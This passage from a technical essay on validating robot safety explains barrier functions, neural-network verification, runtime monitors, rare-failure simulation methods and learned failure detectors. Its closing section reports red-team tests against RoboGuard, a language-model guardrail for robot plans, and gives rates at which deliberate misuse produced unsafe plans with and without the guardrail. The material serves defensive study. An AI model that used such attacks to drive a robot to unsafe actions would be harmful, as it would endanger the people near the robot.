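If γ is 2 per second, a robot driving at 1.5 metres per second has to start slowing when the person is about 2.5 metres away. At 2 metres it must decelerate by at least 1.2 metres per second squared, and at 0.94 metres it must brake as hard as it can. The filter leaves the learned controller's command unchanged if it stays within this limit, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest allowed command.

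The inequality assumes that commands take effect immediately. In 0.1 seconds of reaction time, the robot and the person come 0.31 metres closer. The designer has to subtract that distance from the margin, which brings the point of full braking back to 1.25 metres.

Finding h is the hard part. One braking formula was enough here, but a humanoid also has to keep its balance with motors of limited strength. Close to a person, it might have no command that both avoids a collision and keeps it upright. Until an engineer can show that a safe command always exists, h is only a candidate barrier function.

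### What can be proved about a neural network

All three methods take the person's position as an input. If a neural network estimates that position from a camera image, somebody still has to show that its estimates are correct.

Neural-network verification starts with a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. The verifier proves that every input in the set gives an output with that property, finds an input that doesn't, or runs out of time. For example, a small network might take the robot's speed and its distance from a person and return an acceleration. An engineer could try to prove that the network always commands full braking when the person is closer than 1.25 metres. Such a proof would be useful because the inputs are physical quantities and the engineer can state exactly which outputs are safe.

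Many verifiers carry ranges of values through the network, one layer at a time. If a unit calculates 2x − y, with x between 1 and 1.2 and y between 0.5 and 1, the result must lie between 1 and 1.9. These ranges become too wide because the method doesn't track how values are related. For example, x − x is always zero, but subtracting the range 1 to 1.2 from itself gives −0.2 to 0.2.

The verifier can get tighter ranges by splitting the problem into cases. A common type of unit returns zero for a negative value and leaves a positive one unchanged, so every unit whose input could be either negative or positive doubles the number of cases. With 300 such units, there are about 10<sup>90</sup> cases. Good verifiers settle many cases at once, but large networks remain difficult. He, Fan and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* that most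 robots of the kind they study use models with millions of parameters. They conclude that proofs of complete safety have not been successfully adopted in complex safety-critical fields because the calculations are too heavy and the results too cautious.

Nobody has a formula for which combinations of the 921,600 numbers in a 640 by 480 colour image show a person, and more computing power would not provide one. Engineers therefore often start with a single labelled photo and prove that the network gives the same answer if every pixel changes slightly. If the person takes one step sideways, thousands of pixels change a lot, and the proof does not cover the new image. The proof may also hold around a photo that the network gets wrong, so a network that misses everyone in a yellow vest could provably keep missing them when the pixels change slightly.

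*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) uses networks to predict the positions of a person's joints from camera images. It measures the networks' errors instead of trying to prove that they recognise people. Each predicted position is surrounded by a sphere large enough to contain the true position 99.99% of the time on calibration data, and SARA shield uses these spheres as the person's reachable set. SARA shield's geometry is still proved, but it now relies on a statistical claim about where the person is.

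The researchers calculated at most 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours, just inside the range for performance level d, though they say this alone is not enough to reach that level. The calculation used 265 billion simulated placements of a person around the robot, but those placements replay a few hundred failed predictions, all from recordings of one test subject. They also removed any movement faster than 2 metres per second from the test data, because the standard they followed assumes that nobody moves faster, so the result provides no evidence about a person who runs.

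### Errors that a proof leaves in place

According to Mitsch and colleagues, formal verification "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic". If dust halves the warehouse robot's braking, the theorem that assumes full braking is still true but no longer applies to the robot, which would need 2.19 metres instead of 1.25.

The property chosen for a proof may also allow the accident that matters. Mitsch and colleagues proved another version for robots that cannot see all around them. In this version, a collision with an unseen obstacle does not count against the robot if it was going slowly enough to stop within the area it could see. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but the robot could satisfy the property and still hit the worker who steps out from between the racks.

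People can also make mistakes in the numbers they put into a proved formula or calculate from it. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* lists the same five example distances for moving obstacles as for stationary ones. In one example, the robot and the obstacle both move at 1 metre per second. The printed distance is 0.61 metres, but the proved formula gives 1.70. The theorem still holds because the prover never checked the table, but an engineer who copied the printed distance could build a robot that hits people.

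*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* has a similar problem with an input. It calculates a required distance of 0.236 metres from an industrial arm moving at 5 metres per second, before allowing for reach or errors in the person's position. It gives the arm a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of only 5 centimetres. An arm that braked evenly would travel 25 centimetres in that time, which would raise the required distance to 0.436 metres.

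Verified software has also failed because its proofs relied on false assumptions. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three verified programs that run across several computers. They found 16 bugs caused by false assumptions, mostly at the boundary between verified and unverified code. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. A robot has the same kind of boundary wherever an unverified driver passes scanner readings to a verified controller. If the driver reports "no reading" as a very large distance, the controller will behave as proved but treat the path as clear, even if something is blocking it.

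The aviation industry has avoided accidents from software that fails to meet its requirements while making very little use of formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets its requirements), according to Bloomfield and Rushby. It relies mainly on code reviews, static analysis (automated checks of the code without running it) and testing, which are slow and expensive. A robot maker that cannot afford so much review may gain more from a proof than an aircraft maker would, but it still has to write the right requirements.

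### Checking the assumptions while the robot runs

Defenders of formal verification reply that the robot can check the assumptions itself. Mitsch and colleagues use a method called ModelPlex, which turns the verified model into a monitor. The monitor compares each new set of measurements with the previous one to check whether the model allows the change. It checks, for example, that no obstacle is moving faster than V and that the controller chose a permitted action. If a check fails, the robot stops. The monitor's conditions are derived by proof, so the main controller can remain unverified.

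This works well for assumptions about the robot's own behaviour. A timer can detect when the safety controller takes longer than 0.1 seconds, and wheel sensors can detect when the robot is going too fast. In either case the robot has less room to stop, so the designer has to add some distance to allow for it.

The person running at 4 metres per second is a harder test. Suppose the scanner needs 0.1 seconds to measure her speed. The robot then needs 3 metres of separation to detect that she is running, react and stop. If she comes down a long aisle, the monitor detects her speed in time for the robot to stop. If she comes around a corner 2 metres away, the monitor correctly detects that she has broken the assumption, but the robot is still moving at about 0.85 metres per second when she reaches it. Without the monitor it would have been moving at 1 metre per second, so the monitor makes very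 little difference in this case.

She might also walk at a normal pace until she is 1.3 metres away and then start to run. No earlier measurement could have revealed this, because the proof's assumption is about what she will do over the next half second.

The designer could assume that everyone might run, but the distance would then be 2.45 metres before allowances, and the robot would stop for many people who were never in danger. The effect can be severe in tight spaces. In one example from Mitsch and colleagues, where obstacles move at up to 2 metres per second, the robot is not allowed to drive at all through a doorway that leaves 25 centimetres of clearance.

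They also suggest setting V from the range of speeds people reach, for example at two standard deviations above the average. The guarantee then holds only with a certain probability. If speeds follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of people exceed that limit. Not all of them would be hit, but if they were, the stop's failure rate would be 230 times the warehouse company's limit of one in 10,000 demands. The company would have to set V much higher and know how often people run in its aisles. He and colleagues would go further and try to prove a limit on the overall risk rather than safety in every scenario.

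The robot cannot check some assumptions from the data it has. If the scanner misses a person, the monitor has no measurement of that person to compare with the model. The robot also cannot measure its full braking force without braking. It could test its brakes at the start of every shift, but a test on the clean floor beside the charging station would not detect dust in the aisle where it has to stop.

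## How can simulation measure failures too rare to observe?

A simulator can put a virtual worker in front of a virtual robot thousands of times an hour without hurting anybody. It can also model people who break a proof's assumptions, such as someone who starts to run when she is only 1.3 metres from the robot. Engineers use simulators both to find failures and to estimate how often they happen, and a method that does one well may be useless for the other.

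### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Testers look for failures by simulating the conditions that seem most likely to cause them. They might run 1,000 simulations in which a worker steps out 0.8 metres ahead of the robot on a dusty floor. If the robot hits the worker in 300 of them, the testers have found a problem to fix. But the 30% failure rate applies only to those conditions, and people rarely step out like that. To estimate the failure rate across all demands, the testers also need to know how often each condition occurs in the warehouse.

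*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction for self-driving cars. It cites an old study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix many such faults without making the system noticeably more reliable.

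Tests aimed at difficult scenarios can take longer to find important faults than random tests. Suppose testers divide the warehouse robot's demands into 20 types and give each type 5% of the tests. If the only dangerous fault affects a type that makes up 1% of real demands, that type gets five times as many tests as it would under random testing, but if the type makes up 40% of real demands, it gets only an eighth as many. Zhao and colleagues add that even covering the whole list of scenarios leaves the remaining risk unknown.

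The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to simulate each kind of demand as frequently as it occurs in reality and count the failures. If each run fails with probability p, then n runs produce about np failures, and the estimated rate has a relative standard error of about 1/√(np). A 10% error therefore takes about 100 failures. Suppose the company wants a separate limit on deaths, and the robot would kill someone on one demand in a million. Estimating that rate with a 10% error would take about 100 million runs.

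If each run takes ten seconds, 100 million runs take about 32 years on one processor or 12 days on a thousand. A large company could do this once, but it would have to repeat the work after every software update.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be the natural probability of conditions x, and q(x) the probability with which the tester simulates them. Let f(x) be 1 if the robot fails under those conditions and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate from n runs is

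p ≈ (1/n) Σ f(x<sub>i</sub>) P(x<sub>i</sub>)/q(x<sub>i</sub>)

Each run has weight P/q. If a condition occurs 1,000 times as often in the simulation as in the warehouse, each failure under that condition counts as one thousandth of a failure.

Suppose x describes how much longer than usual the robot takes to stop. It follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The robot kills someone whenever x is above 4.75, which has a probability of 1.02 in a million. The tester instead draws x from a bell curve centred on 4.75, so about half of the runs end in a death. Each run has a weight of e<sup>11.28 − 4.75x</sup>, which is one in 79,000 at x = 4.75 and one in 853,000 at x = 5.25. With these weights, about 540 runs give the same 10% error as 100 million ordinary ones.

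Now suppose the robot can also kill someone by stopping so abruptly that the heavy box it carries flies off its arm. This happens whenever x is below −4.75, so the true probability of a death doubles to 2.03 in a million. The tester doesn't know about the second danger and keeps sampling around 4.75.

| Dangers | Where the tester samples | Runs | True deaths per million demands | Typical estimate | Error the tester would report |
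|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow stops | Natural frequencies | 100 million | 1.02 | 1.02 | 10% |
| Slow stops | Around 4.75 | 540 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 10% |
| Slow and abrupt stops | Around 4.75 | 540 | 2.03 | 1.02 | 10% |
| Slow and abrupt stops | Half around 4.75, half around −4.75 | 540 | 2.03 | 2.03 | 10% |

In the third row, the estimate is half the true value, and the error can't be detected from the data. Importance sampling is correct on average as long as q is above zero wherever the robot can fail, and a bell curve is above zero everywhere. But the average is correct only because it includes values below −4.75, which have a weight of several hundred trillion and would come up about once in 10<sup>21</sup> runs, too rarely to appear in any real simulation.

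The last row shows that the second danger costs nothing extra to measure once the tester knows about it. The difficulty is finding it.

### Splitting a rare failure into steps

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For the warehouse robot, the tester could follow the gap between the robot and the person:

1. Simulate 5,400 demands at their natural frequencies, and find the gap that only one run in ten gets below. This is the first level.
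2. Save the state of the simulation at the moment each of those runs crosses the level.
3. Start 5,400 new runs from the saved states, with fresh random events from then on, and find the next gap that one in ten gets below.
4. Repeat until the last level is a fatal collision, then multiply the fractions.

If there are six levels and one run in ten passes each, the probability of a fatal collision is one in a million. Estimating it with an error of about 10% takes 32,400 runs. The real error is somewhat larger, because runs that start from the same saved state share a history.

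Splitting estimates a probability without any weights, because every fraction it uses comes from events at their natural frequencies. The simulator must be able to save its state and restart from it. He et al., who want to prove limits on a robot's overall risk, list splitting and importance sampling as ways to avoid an impractical number of runs.

Like importance sampling, splitting can miss a whole type of failure. Suppose most fatal collisions happen because something has blocked the scanner since the start of the run, and one run in 100,000 starts with a blocked scanner. Probably none of the first 5,400 runs does. All later runs start from those, so the estimate leaves out most fatal collisions.

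### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable way a system can fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search as a game in which a learning algorithm controls everything in the simulation that would otherwise be random. For the warehouse robot, it would work like this:

1. The algorithm chooses the next disturbance, such as a step by the worker or an error in the scanner's reading.
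2. The simulator moves forward one instant. The algorithm receives a penalty that is larger for less likely disturbances.
3. When the run ends, the algorithm receives a further large penalty unless the robot has hit the worker. This penalty grows with the gap that remained between them.
4. The algorithm adjusts its choices to reduce the total penalty and plays again, many thousands of times.

The penalty for each disturbance is the negative logarithm of its probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the collision with the smallest total penalty is the most likely one. Without these penalties, the search would return failures of little interest. Lee and colleagues point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, and no self-driving system could avoid that crash.

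Researchers used the search method on prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of impending collisions, and reported the near collisions the search found to the developers. The search treats the system as a black box, and one version needs access only to the simulator's random number generator. Another version looks for situations in which one system fails and another does not. A robot company could use that version to check whether a software update has introduced new failures.

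Later work improved the search and applied it to other systems. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, found likelier failures than the earlier tree search, and did so more efficiently. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), Moss, Lee and colleagues looked for inconsistencies in the routes that an aircraft's flight computer predicts. Their search found more failures, and likelier ones, than the baseline methods.

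Adaptive stress testing does not give a failure probability, because the search may return only one of many paths to failure. A thousand different paths to a collision, each with a one-in-a-billion chance, add up to a one-in-a-million chance. The search can still help estimate that total. If several searches from different starting points had found both slow and abrupt stops, the tester in the earlier example would have known to sample around both.

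### From self-driving cars to learned samplers

With a single number x, the tester can choose by hand where to sample. But a drive through traffic involves many vehicles that each make a new decision several times a second, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all those decisions. If a run contains 50 decisions that are each 1.5 times more likely in the simulation than in reality, its weight is about one in 640 million. A crash without those decisions can have a weight near or above one, and would then count for more than all the other crashes together. This is why *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* warns that importance sampling can become severely inefficient in complex scenarios.

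*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) dealt with this by changing as few decisions as possible. The vehicles around the test car behave naturally almost all the time. At selected moments, a neural network raises the probability that one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. All other decisions keep their natural probabilities, so their ratios are one and they leave the weight unchanged.

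The network has to learn which moments matter, but hardly any driving data contain a crash. Feng and colleagues therefore deleted the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the rest. In one exercise, where the network was trained only to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned to cause crashes from the shortened data, but learned nothing useful when trained on all the data.

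In a simulation of 400 metres of two-lane highway, the test car crashed 0.16 times per million drives in natural traffic. In the altered traffic it crashed about 3,200 times per million drives, and the weights corrected for this increase when estimating the natural rate. Measuring that rate to within 30% with 90% confidence took an average of 91,000 drives instead of 190 million, making the method about 2,100 times faster. For 25-kilometre drives, it was about 940 times faster.

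Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic to what the car perceived. They reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, while natural traffic would have required more than 20 million drives on each. They didn't run those millions of drives, so they had no independent check on the track results. They did have one for the highway simulation, where they also ran 234 million drives in natural traffic and got matching crash rates.

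The same work includes an example of the hidden error in the table above. In one version of the training, the network gathered its own data by following its current strategy. Its traffic caused more crashes as training continued, which looked like progress, but the weighted estimate of the crash rate came out too low. Feng and colleagues fixed this by collecting data with a separate strategy that did not change during training.

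Researchers have since applied learned samplers to other machines. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, trained a sampler that chooses each disturbance based on the system's current state. On four test systems, its estimates of failure probability were more accurate than those from plain sampling and earlier kinds of importance sampling.

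He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, studied systems including a four-legged robot on rough terrain and robot arms pushed as they work. A small network learns from earlier runs to score how likely each candidate condition is to end in failure. For the four-legged robot, it scores 10,000 patches of terrain. The sampler then favours high-scoring patches but leaves every patch some chance of selection.

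The scores only rank the patches and are not accurate probabilities. A poor score makes the estimate less efficient but not wrong on average, because the weights depend on how often the sampler chose each patch, which the computer records exactly. He, Tian and colleagues mainly used the sampler to collect training data, and failure rates in the walking and arm tasks fell by 59% to 67%. Those figures measure how much the robots improved and provide little evidence of how accurately the sampler can estimate a very rare failure.

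### The cost of a guarantee

A tester who fears that the sampler has missed something can draw some of the runs at their natural frequencies. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use such a mixture to calculate an upper limit on the failure probability. First, a statistical model learns roughly where failures occur by testing points near the border between safe and unsafe conditions. A share α of the runs then comes from that region and the rest from natural conditions. As a result, no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability after N runs is at most

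average + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

where the average is the weighted estimate and V is the variance of the weighted results.

The method was tested on a simulated car following another car and on a simulated drone. For the drone, a million runs gave an upper limit of 1.38% on the failure rate, compared with 1.43% from the same number of ordinary runs and a true value of about 1.37%. The learned region missed some of the drone's failures, but the natural runs compensated for them. This is easy when failures are as common as 1%, since 10,000 natural runs contain about 100 of them.

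Guaranteeing a failure rate below one in a million this way takes more runs than ordinary simulation. With 95% confidence and half of the runs from each source, the last term of the formula alone is about 17/N, so keeping it below one in a million takes 17 million runs. Ordinary simulation can support the same claim with 3 million failure-free runs, by the 3/r rule.

Improving the formula would not remove the basic problem. If testers have no idea where a second kind of failure might be, only the natural runs are likely to find it, and showing that its probability is below r takes about 3/r of those runs. Importance sampling is thousands of times faster only when testers have another reason to believe that the sampler covers every important way to fail, such as a hazard analysis, repeated searches or a proof for the remaining conditions.

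### How simulators differ from reality

The methods described so far measure the failure rate of the simulated robot. He and colleagues divide the possible error into three parts. The first comes from running too few simulations, and more runs reduce it. More runs don't reduce the other two, which come from differences between the simulated robot and the real one, and between the simulated surroundings and the real ones.

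Small inaccuracies in a simulator distort its estimates of rare events much more than its estimates of common ones. Suppose the standard deviation of real stopping times is 10% larger than the simulator assumes. The share of stops more than one simulated standard deviation slower than average rises from 16% to 18%, a change few people would notice. The share more than 4.75 simulated standard deviations slower, at which point the robot kills someone, rises almost eightfold.

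Contact is hard to simulate because it depends on surface details that nobody has measured. A simulator typically calculates friction from a few numbers, which can be right for a clean floor but wrong for a dusty one, where the warehouse robot has half its braking force. An algorithm that searches for failures may also find some that are caused by flaws in the simulator. If it reports that a box slid out of the gripper, engineers have to check whether a real box would do the same.

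Simulated sensor errors are often less correlated than real ones, so a simulation can underestimate the chance of several misses in a row. Suppose the real scanner fails to detect a person in 1% of its sweeps. If the simulator draws each error independently, three misses in a row have a one-in-a-million chance. But if the scanner misses people because they are wearing black trousers, it will probably miss them on the second and third sweeps too, and the chance of three misses in a row could be almost one in 100.

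Human behaviour affects both what happens in a simulated run and how often that kind of run should occur. Real people react to the robot and change their habits as they come to trust it, but simulated people may follow recorded paths. If twice as many people crouch in the aisles as the simulator assumes, the real rate of accidents with crouching people will be twice the estimate, even if the simulator's physics is accurate.

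He and colleagues suggest treating conditions differently depending on whether the robot influences them. The robot does not affect the weather, so the frequencies of weather conditions can come from records. For people who might try to defeat the safety system, they suggest assuming the worst behaviour that is still reasonable. This makes the result partly a worst case and no longer a prediction of the average.

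DNV, the assurance company that took part in Dietrich's work, states in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that the upper limit holds only if the simulator resembles the real system well enough and the assumed operating conditions are appropriate. The company argues that a claim with stated assumptions is still better than "we found no failures", because others can examine and challenge the assumptions.

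### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

A simulator with a consistent error can still be useful if engineers measure the error. They run some trials both with the real robot and in a simulation of the same situation, then use the difference to correct the simulated results. Statisticians call this kind of correction prediction-powered inference.

Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 85% of 2,000 simulated attempts to pick up an object. In 60 paired trials, it succeeds 86% of the time in simulation and 78% in reality. The simulator is therefore too optimistic by about 8 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 77%. In general, if f is the simulated result and Y the real one, the estimate is

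(average of f over the extra simulations) + (average of Y − f over the pairs)

The variance of the estimate is about Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n, where f is the simulated result, Y is the real result, N is the number of extra simulations, and n is the number of real-simulated pairs. When N is large, the first term is close to zero, so the variance is about Var(Y − f)/n. The n real results alone would give a variance of Var(Y)/n, so simulation is worth adding only if the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results themselves.

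Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested the method on a real arm that picked up toy kitchen items and similar objects. They made 3D models of about 120 real objects for the pairs and took more objects from an online collection. They scored each trial from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success). They tested a controller trained on a single task, as well as π<sub>0</sub>, a general-purpose robot model they had trained further on seven objects.

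| Controller | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Single-task controller | 0.72 | More than 25% |
| π<sub>0</sub>, four starting positions | 0.59 | More than 20% |
| π<sub>0</sub>, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | None |

With 60 pairs and 700 extra simulations, the 90% confidence interval for the single-task controller's average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 without simulation. In the second case, Badithela and colleagues increased the number of extra simulations to 50,000 by reusing objects, but the interval stopped shrinking at a width set by the 60 pairs.

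In the last case, π<sub>0</sub> did well from all three positions, in both reality and simulation. The simulator got the general level of difficulty right but could not predict which objects the real arm would have trouble with. This is a bad sign for safety work, where the robot nearly always succeeds and the goal is to find the rare situations in which it fails.

Real and simulated attempts are hard to pair because the same arm can succeed once and fail the next time from what looks like the same position. To account for this, Badithela and colleagues gave both versions of the controller the same random seed and averaged 20 simulated attempts from slightly different positions for each real one. Their guarantee assumes that the extra simulated objects come from the same population as the real ones, but they could only select similar objects because no large enough collection of matched ones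 exists.

### Video models as simulators

Building a detailed physical simulation of a warehouse takes a lot of work. An action-conditioned video model may reduce that work. This type of neural network, trained on recordings, takes an image of a scene and a robot's next movements and generates a video of what would happen. The robot's controller receives the generated images and chooses its next movement, and the model then generates the next part of the video. An engineer can create a new scene from a photo or a written description instead of modelling every object.

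Badithela and colleagues write that interest in using video models to test robots is growing, but that these models can hallucinate and still have great difficulty reproducing real dynamics. For example, a box might pass through a person's leg in the generated video, and the test would record no collision. Studies they cite found that simulators, including some video models, rank controllers or conditions in about the same order as real trials do. Such a ranking helps a developer choose between two controllers, but it doesn't show how often the better one fails.

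Video models are particularly hard to use for rare failures because they learn what happens in a collision or a fall from their training videos, and ordinary recordings contain few of either. The tester also still has to determine how often each scene occurs in the warehouse, because a model's ability to generate a scene doesn't show how common it is. Paired trials can correct a video model just as they correct a physical simulator. As future work, Badithela and colleagues propose measuring how closely video models match real results.

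### Why a few hundred pairs cannot check the rare region

Zhao and colleagues propose a test for whether a simulator is accurate enough to estimate risk. In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%), while the simulator gives a rate of 2.25% in 2,000 runs. The tester wants 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but the data support only about 83%. After engineers improve the simulator, it gives 2.9% and passes. The tester then runs 50,000 simulations and finds a near-miss rate between 2.69% and 2.98%.

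That narrow range applies to the simulator. The test allowed simulation and road results to differ by 2 percentage points, more than ten times the uncertainty that remains after 50,000 runs. That tolerance may be acceptable for near misses at a rate of 3%, but it would be meaningless for deaths at a rate of one in a million.

Suppose the warehouse company runs 300 paired trials at natural frequencies, and the robot stops in time in all of them, both in reality and in simulation. The measured correction is then zero. But by the 3/r rule, the trials show only that the real robot fails on fewer than 1% of demands, with 95% confidence. That bound is 100 times the company's limit for failed stops and 10,000 times the one-in-a-million risk of death it wants to measure. Zhao and colleagues warn that a small sample without failures may lead a tester to approve a simulator that leaves out the failures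 the sample missed.

For example, suppose one real demand in 1,000 happens on a dusty patch of floor, where the robot fails one time in ten. Dust alone causes a failure on one demand in 10,000. If the simulator omits dust and estimates a failure rate of one in a million, its estimate is too low by a factor of about 100. There is a 74% chance that none of the 300 real trials takes place on a dusty patch, and a 97% chance that dust causes no failures in them.

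Engineers can learn more from each trial by comparing stopping times instead of counting failures. With 300 measurements, they can estimate how much stopping times vary to within about 4%. If the times follow a bell curve, a 4% error in the spread can change the estimated probability of a time more than 4.75 standard deviations above the average by a factor of more than two. The measurements also can't show that the bell curve continues that far, because typically only one of the 300 would be more than 3 standard deviations from the average.

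Badithela and colleagues suggest choosing real trials where the simulator is likely to be least accurate. If the company suspects dust, it could run 300 paired trials with a dummy on a dusty floor, which would produce about 30 failures and quickly reveal the simulator's error. Engineers could do the same for black trousers, heavy loads and every other condition they can think of and reproduce.

They could also stage the conditions under which the simulated robot fails, but those trials mainly reveal false alarms, in which the simulated robot hits someone and the real one stops safely. The dangerous errors are missed hazards, in which the simulated robot stops safely and the real one does not. The simulated robot stops safely in far more conditions than it fails in, and a few hundred trials of those conditions will usually agree with the simulation even if it is wrong about one demand in 10,000.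 Zhao and colleagues consider false alarms tolerable and missed hazards catastrophic, but note that their test does not yet treat the two differently.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that trust in a simulator also has to come from the quality of its physical models and of its development. Testers would then combine this evidence with the trial results. For the warehouse robot, gathering the evidence could mean measuring friction on each type of floor and recording how the scanner responds to dark clothing. They leave the mathematics of combining the evidence to future work.

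## Can a guardrail that is itself a learned model be validated?

The warehouse robot's laser scanner can measure how far away an object is, say 1.3 metres, but cannot identify it. The distance is enough to prevent many collisions, but not to stop the robot from picking up a box that is leaking bleach or, in a kitchen, handing somebody a pan straight off the stove. A thermometer could detect the hot pan, but nobody can fit a separate sensor for every harmful thing a robot might do with ordinary objects. Recognising such hazards in general takes a model trained on many examples.

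A scanner can also be too cautious because it cannot tell what it has detected. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, describes a robot arm that shares a factory hall with workers and automated vehicles. The arm has to stop for a person but should keep working when a vehicle passes. A scanner would stop it for both, so the researchers use a neural network that detects people.

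They also explain why such a network is hard to validate. Machine learning is most useful where nobody can write an exact specification, such as a definition of what a person looks like, so the training data have to serve as one. They consider it impossible to derive definite performance requirements for the network. Because proofs about image networks cover so little, the safety claim depends heavily on tests that count how often the network misses a hazard.

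### Person detectors

Thumm and colleagues built a camera system that predicts the positions of a person's joints and places a sphere around each one. The spheres are meant to contain the true joint positions 99.99% of the time, which allows 1 in 10,000 to fall outside. On recordings of a person who was not in the networks' training data, about 1.6 in 10,000 fell outside.

This miss rate is very low, but it measures only errors in locating a person the system is already tracking. Thumm and colleagues assume that exactly one person is in view throughout, and they defer handling people who enter or leave the workspace to future work. The test therefore provides no evidence about a worker who steps out from between two racks.

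Product tests check the more basic ability to detect a person at all. *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026), from DGUV Test, the certification body of the German accident insurers, sets out such a test for cameras that warn the drivers of construction machines. A test person stands or kneels in at least 20 positions around a stationary machine, once in a high-visibility vest and helmet and once without. The person then stands in at least 10 positions behind something that hides about a third of the body, again with and without them. The system has to detect the person in every trial, at least 60 in total.

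By the 3/r rule, 60 successes show with 95% confidence only that the system misses at most 5% of people under those conditions. The conditions exclude heavy rain, dust, fog and smoke. A 5% limit may be acceptable for a warning to a driver who is also watching, but the warehouse robot's stop must fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, which is 500 times stricter.

### Detectors of unfamiliar situations and impending failure

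A second model could warn the robot when the first is likely to be wrong. One approach is to flag any input that looks unlike the training data, but a network can also fail on inputs that look ordinary. Thumm and colleagues' system includes such a check, set to flag about 10% of inputs. The check distinguished images of people from images of tigers almost perfectly, but it filtered out only 2 of the 436 predictions in which a joint fell outside its sphere.

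Stopping the robot for every flagged image would also be impractical. The system predicts movement from the last 50 images, so if it flagged 5% of images at random and needed all 50 to be unflagged, it would have no prediction 92% of the time. Thumm and colleagues instead let the system continue from its earlier predictions, but they did not calibrate the 99.99% figure for that case.

In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict directly when a standard detector will miss a person in a photo. A general-purpose vision model processes the same photo, and the monitor rejects the photo if the two networks' internal signals don't match.

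They tested the monitor on 2,693 everyday photos containing 10,777 people:

| Photos | People the detector missed |
|---|---|
| All everyday photos, no monitor | 35.7% |
| Everyday photos accepted by three general checks for unfamiliar images | 34.5% to 34.9% |
| Everyday photos accepted by the new monitor | 15.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog photos accepted by the new monitor | 28.6% |
| Average over six unusual image types accepted by the new monitor | 65.8% |

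These figures don't predict how often a robot would miss a worker directly ahead, because the test counts a person as missed even if the detector finds them but draws the box inaccurately, and five of the six unusual types are images such as cartoons and tattoos. The results still show that predicting failure works better than flagging unfamiliar images, and that a threshold chosen on everyday photos can be much less protective on other kinds of images. In the last row, for example, the monitor approved images in which the detector missed most of the people.

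Failure detectors can also monitor the robot's movements. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) studied robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A small network reads the model's internal signals, scores how likely the current attempt is to fail, and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold.

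The detector for one real robot arm was trained and calibrated on 148 attempts, then tested with changes such as new objects, clutter and different lighting. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, averaged 0.54 over nine alarm settings. Raising an alarm on every attempt would have scored 0.73. A detector that catches a given share of the failures scores at least that share of 0.73, so this one caught at most 74% of them on average. It did better with another control model, scoring 0.81 compared with 0.77 for constant alarms.

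Failing to pick up a cube usually hurts nobody, so these are not miss rates for dangerous events. Developers can collect many examples of failed grasps, but dangerous failures are much rarer.

### Language-model checks on a robot's plan

Some robots use a language model to plan a whole task before they move, which gives a guardrail time to check the plan. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built a checker called RoboGuard that works in two stages:

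1. A second language model receives general rules, such as not to harm anyone, along with the robot's current map of places, people and objects. It translates the rules into precise constraints, such as never entering the area where a particular person is standing.
2. Conventional software checks the plan against the constraints and replaces it if it breaks one. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the constraints.

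The second language model never sees the user's instructions, which makes it harder for a malicious user to manipulate. Ravichandran and colleagues tested several ways of deliberately misusing the robot, with 210 simulated trials for each. The most effective method prepared without access to RoboGuard led to unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials when the robot had no guardrail, and in 2.3% when it had one. When the attacker had full access to RoboGuard's internal state, the rate with the guardrail rose to 5.2%. A real wheeled robot carried out no unsafe plans in 35 misuse trials, and RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks.

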